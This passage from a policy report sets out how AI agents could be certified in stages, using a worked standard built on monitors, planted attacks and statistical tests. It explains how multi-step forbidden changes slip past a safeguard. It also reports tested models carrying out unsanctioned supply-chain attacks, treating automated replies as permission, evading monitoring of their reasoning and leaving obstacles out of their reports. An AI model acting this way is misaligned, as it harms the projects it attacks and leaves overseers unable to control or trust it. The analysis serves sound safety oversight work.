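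Under ARI's proposal, private firms could eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is adequate. At first, government examiners would do all the work. In the second phase, the developer would also choose an accredited firm for each type of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another. The government would keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff didn't lose the skill.

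ARI also wants a rule that safety margins can never fall from one revision of the standard to the next. ASTM's 2023 drone standard shows why the rule would be hard to apply. It relaxed some limits on equipment faults by a factor of ten, which might or might not have raised the overall risk. To find out, a regulator would need a measure of overall risk, and ARI doesn't propose one.

The reports of Amodei's proposal to regulate AI like aviation also don't give the performance figures an AI agency would need to test against. Goel's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* lists mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological risks, autonomy and automated research. In aviation, the FAA can test a radar because RTCA has written down the required range and accuracy.

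His waiting period comes closest to a phase, since a new model could do only limited work until the period ended. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. The number of days matters less than what people check during them, because a model that nobody used for 90 days would provide no evidence about its failure rate. If staff gave the model 1,000 representative tasks a day and found no serious failure, 14 days would support an upper limit of about one failure in 4,700 tasks. The same result over 90 days would support a limit of about one in 30,000.

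OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei's extension. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

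OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. If one model splits a passage into 100 pieces with a perplexity of 4, and another splits it into 50 pieces with a perplexity of 16, both give the whole passage the same probability (4¹⁰⁰ equals 16⁵⁰). Dividing the passage's log-probability by the length of the text, instead of by the number of pieces, would correct this. Outsiders would still need a common test passage and a way to run the models on it, because OpenAI's published figures were measured on internal code and nobody else can verify them.

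### Objections to certification

Critics worry that large companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, made this complaint about Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and added that the plan does nothing to control the officials who could block models. ARI's spending threshold would exempt most start-ups, and its requirement for court approval limits the officials. The burden would still be heavier for smaller covered developers. If two examiners each tested for five types of risk, at $1 million per examination, the $10 million total would be 10 percent of the smallest covered developer's training budget, but 0.1 percent for a company that spends $10 billion.

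Capture can also happen when the regulator depends on the company's experts. The FAA had left much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and after the two crashes Congress required the FAA to approve those employees individually. ARI would route examiners' fees through a government fund, limit how much of an examining firm's income may come from one developer, and rotate the examiners. These rules address examiners' financial and personal ties to developers, but the developers would still employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

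Standards may also be too slow. The FAA's order covering drone approaches to airports came nearly nine years after RTCA's first DAA standard, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A committee can avoid some of this delay by standardising the parts that change slowly. For example, the requirement "fewer than one unauthorised payment in 100,000 tasks, at 95 percent confidence" could apply to several generations of models while testers updated the tasks. ARI's emergency power is for dangers that appear between revisions.

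The shortage of qualified testers is harder to fix. ARI acknowledges that no independent private market exists yet. If six developers each needed ten examinations a year, and each examination took as much work as Apollo's six people will do in four months, testing would occupy 120 specialists full time. The government would also be competing with the developers to hire them. To reduce the workload, a standard could start with the few uses that could do the most damage, and programs could do the repetitive checks, such as attempting every forbidden action.

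Even with enough testers, an audit could give false assurance. A reader may take "we found no evidence of danger" to mean "this is safe", although an AAL-1 auditor has seen only what the company offered. Progressive lawmakers argue that slowing development isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people can't control. Amodei replies that a ban is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build such systems first.

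A second examiner adds little if both use the same tests, because they may miss the same problems, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. ARI would investigate when two examiners disagree substantially, but that wouldn't catch errors they both make.

AI auditors therefore need oversight themselves. ARI wants a body like the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, and so do Brundage and colleagues. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these were established firms working to detailed standards, and an AI auditor would have fewer such firms and standards to learn from.

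Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Under a staged standard, the certificate could list the model version, permissions and phase, so that a customer could see that a certificate for version 5.1 doesn't cover version 5.2.

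## Worked example of a three-phase standard for a software agent

The following standard and its limits are fictional. The standard covers an AI agent that maintains a company's software by fixing bugs, updating libraries and repairing failed tests. It is meant to prevent unauthorised changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer records along with their backups. The target is at most one such change per million tasks.

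A company that gave the agent 1,000 tasks a day would suffer this harm about once every 2.7 years at the target rate. A thousand such companies would together have about one case a day, so a regulator might want a stricter figure. The standard also has to define a task, because a developer who split each job into 50 steps and counted every step as a task could report a rate 50 times lower without changing the agent. In this example, a task is one work request from a person, however many steps it takes.

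### Splitting the target

By the 3/p rule, demonstrating the target directly would take about 3 million tasks without the harm. At 1,000 tasks a day that is more than eight years, during which the developer couldn't update the model. The standard therefore splits the target into three parts:

harm per task = out-of-scope attempts per task × share the safeguard misses × share of missed changes that nobody can reverse

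1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10

An *out-of-scope attempt* is any action beyond the work request and the agent's written permissions. For example, an agent asked to update a payment library might try to delete a database table. The *safeguard* is a monitoring program that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. To measure how often it misses a forbidden action, testers use *planted attempts*, in which they instruct a copy of the agent to do something forbidden and hide it. In a *restoration trial*, staff deliberately make a damaging change, then try to undo it within four hours without losing data.

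| Quantity | Limit | Failure-free test, 95% confidence in each limit | Failure-free test, 95% confidence in all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attempts | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 tasks | 4,093 tasks |
| Attempts the safeguard misses | 1 in 100 | 299 planted attempts | 408 planted attempts |
| Missed changes that nobody can reverse | 1 in 10 | 29 restoration trials | 39 restoration trials |

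Each 95 percent limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could reach 15 percent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this combined chance to at most 5 percent by allowing each test a third of that, or 1.67 percent, which makes each test about 37 percent longer.

The smaller tests would be enough for a pass or fail on the overall target. If the product is above one in a million, at least one of the three quantities must be above its limit, and the agent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that quantity. The larger tests are worth the extra work because later decisions use the three limits separately.

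The agent could finish 4,093 tasks in just over four days. If reading the record of each task takes 15 minutes, one reviewer would need about six months, so the company would have to hire several reviewers or rely partly on programs to find the attempts.

The tests are also hard to pass. An agent that averages one attempt in 1,000 tasks has less than a 2 percent chance of completing 4,093 tasks without one. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, an agent would have to average no more than about one attempt in 39,000 tasks. Testers can make the test more forgiving by deciding in advance to run about 6,050 tasks and allow one attempt. An agent that averages one attempt in 10,000 tasks would then pass 88 percent of the time instead of 66 percent.

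The planted attempts have to differ from one another. Suppose testers write 408 variations on 20 basic tricks, and the safeguard always treats variations of the same trick alike. The testers have in effect run only 20 trials, which support an upper limit of about 14 percent on the miss rate.

### The phases

| | Phase 1: disposable copy | Phase 2: live systems | Phase 3: unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|
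| Envelope | The agent works on a copy of the software without internet access. A person approves every change before staff apply it to the live system. | The agent changes live systems that staff have shown they can restore. People review a random tenth of its tasks within a day. | The agent works alone, but only on listed tasks, such as updating libraries. Testers plant ten attempts a month. |
| Proxy | Out-of-scope attempts per task | Out-of-scope attempts per reviewed task | Share of planted attempts that the safeguard misses |
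| Pass rule | No attempt in 4,093 tasks, no miss in 408 planted attempts and no failure in 39 restoration trials | The same three results on live systems, counting only reviewed tasks | The same three results again for each new model version and each addition to the list |
| Step-back rule | After an attempt, staff find the cause and restart the count. | Return to Phase 1 if the safeguard misses a real attempt or a restoration fails. | Return to Phase 2 if the safeguard misses any attempt, real or planted. Return to Phase 1 after an unauthorised change that nobody can undo. |

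The safeguard stays on in all three phases. Because people review only a tenth of the tasks in Phase 2, the agent has to complete about 41,000 for 4,093 to be reviewed, which takes about 41 days. The planted attempts on live systems use harmless targets, such as a dummy database.

The step-back rule for Phase 2 would be a nuisance for an agent that only just complies. With one attempt in 1,000 tasks and one miss in 100 attempts, the safeguard would miss a real attempt about every 100 days. If both rates were ten times lower, it would miss one about every 27 years. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to do better than the limits require.

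A new model version can make the safeguard less effective even if the safeguard itself hasn't changed. For example, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found it more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. A developer who only repeated the 4,093 tasks for a new version could miss the improved evasion, so the standard also requires new planted attempts.

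### How an agent could pass every test and miss the target

The product formula holds even if the three events aren't independent, as long as each share comes from the right cases. The planted attempts therefore have to resemble the agent's real ones.

Suppose one real attempt in five is of a kind that the safeguard never stops. The agent might spread a forbidden change over several steps that each look harmless, while the testers planted only single-step attempts. If the safeguard misses one in 100 of the other attempts, its true miss rate is

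0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

or 20.8 percent. With the other two quantities at their limits, the harm rate is

0.001 × 0.208 × 0.1 = 0.0000208

or about one in 48,000 tasks. That is about 21 times the target, although the agent passed every test. The company would suffer the harm about every 48 days instead of every 2.7 years, and planting thousands more single-step attempts wouldn't reveal the problem.

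The factor of 21 is close to a worst case, because an agent that made so many attempts would probably fail the 4,093-task test. An agent that averages one attempt in 10,000 tasks is more likely to pass than fail, and with this safeguard its harm rate would be about twice the target.

The result could also be much worse if the attempts that get past the safeguard are the hardest to reverse. An agent that can reach both the live data and the backups could destroy them together. If every undetectable attempt destroyed both, the harm rate would be about 200 times the target. This is a common-cause failure, and the remedy is a design rule that denies the agent any access to the backups.

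Testers could find the safeguard's blind spot quickly if they had a random sample of real attempts. A sample of only 14 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that the safeguard can't detect. However, an agent good enough to pass the tests makes few attempts, so one company may take a long time to collect 14. The standard could require every company to send its real attempts to a shared collection, including those by versions that failed the tests.

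The ten monthly planted attempts in Phase 3 should come from this collection. If a fifth of the collection were of the undetectable kind, the safeguard would have about a 90 percent chance of missing at least one attempt in the first month. A good safeguard that misses only one attempt in 1,000 would cause an unnecessary return to Phase 2 in about one year in nine. The collection can't contain tricks that no model has tried yet, so it only reduces the problem.

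### What a long, harmless first phase shows

A company might prefer to rely on experience. Suppose the agent completes 300,000 tasks over 300 days in Phase 1 without causing the harm. By the 3/p rule, this supports an upper limit of about one harm per 100,000 tasks, which is ten times the target.

Even that limit applies only to Phase 1, where a person approved every change and the agent worked on a disposable copy. Because staff can always replace the copy, the agent could have tried to delete everything on it every day without adding a failure to the record.

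Counting attempts would be more informative. If reviewers checked all 300,000 records and found no out-of-scope attempts, the upper limit on the attempt rate would be about one in 100,000 tasks, 100 times lower than the standard requires. At that limit, even if the safeguard missed 20.8 percent of attempts and one in ten missed changes were irreversible, the harm rate would be about one in 5 million tasks, well within the target.

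But checking them all would take one person more than 35 years at 15 minutes a record. The agent also had fewer ways to exceed its permissions in Phase 1, because the copy had no internet connection or live customer accounts. The Phase 1 count doesn't measure how often the agent would misuse that access, so Phase 2 needs its own count.

### Comparing the attempt rate with published figures

The limit of one attempt per 1,000 tasks is invented, and published figures for real models vary widely. Some of the highest come from AISI, whose post *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its public release. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker inserts malicious code into software that the real target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026),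 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures count only runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project. Many other runs stopped earlier, for instance because the model couldn't pass a test meant to keep bots from opening accounts. Counting every out-of-scope action, such as creating a fake identity, would give higher rates.

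If the fictional agent made attempts in 29.2 percent of its tasks and the other two quantities were at their limits, the harm rate would be 292 times the target. To meet the target, the safeguard could miss at most one attempt in about 29,000. Showing that at 95 percent confidence would take about 88,000 planted attempts without a miss.

But the 29.2 percent rate comes from scenarios designed to elicit this behaviour, not from ordinary use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers told an AI model what kinds of situation were likely to produce the behaviour and had it write 100 scenarios. In these scenarios, the agent faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The result is more like the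 risk in a dangerous encounter between aircraft than the risk per hour of flying.

To convert it into a rate for ordinary work, an analyst would need to know how often such situations arise. If one ordinary task in 1,000 were as tempting and the rest produced no attempts, the overall rate would be about one attempt in 3,400 tasks, within the fictional limit. If one task in 100 were as tempting, the rate would be about one in 340, or three times the limit.

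Small changes to the instructions also matter. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced out-of-scope behaviour in early tests, Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. An operator should include such a sentence, but even with it the rate in these scenarios was 8 percent.

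AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such actions. This makes sense when measuring what a model attempts, but the 29.2 percent rate is not the share of attacks that would get past the public product's safeguards.

The simulation may have affected the result. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, and Astra sometimes gave the simulated setting as a reason for attacking, so it might behave better with real targets. But it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and it claimed to find errors in the simulation that weren't there. In AISI's July tests, other models took unsanctioned action on the live internet, so this kind of behaviour also happens outside simulations.

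OpenAI's own tests were closer to a software agent's work and ranked the two models in the opposite order. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra's work drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent.

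A simulation of 54,000 tasks is large enough to check the fictional limit, because an agent exactly at the limit would make about 54 attempts. But reviewers would first have to establish how many of the monitor's flags were real attempts and how many attempts it missed. The developer also produced both results.

AISI's tests also suggest a change to Phase 1. In the ten most tempting scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Souly and colleagues found that Astra treated this reply as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Phase 1 relies on a person approving every change, so the standard should accept only a named person's approval of a specific action.
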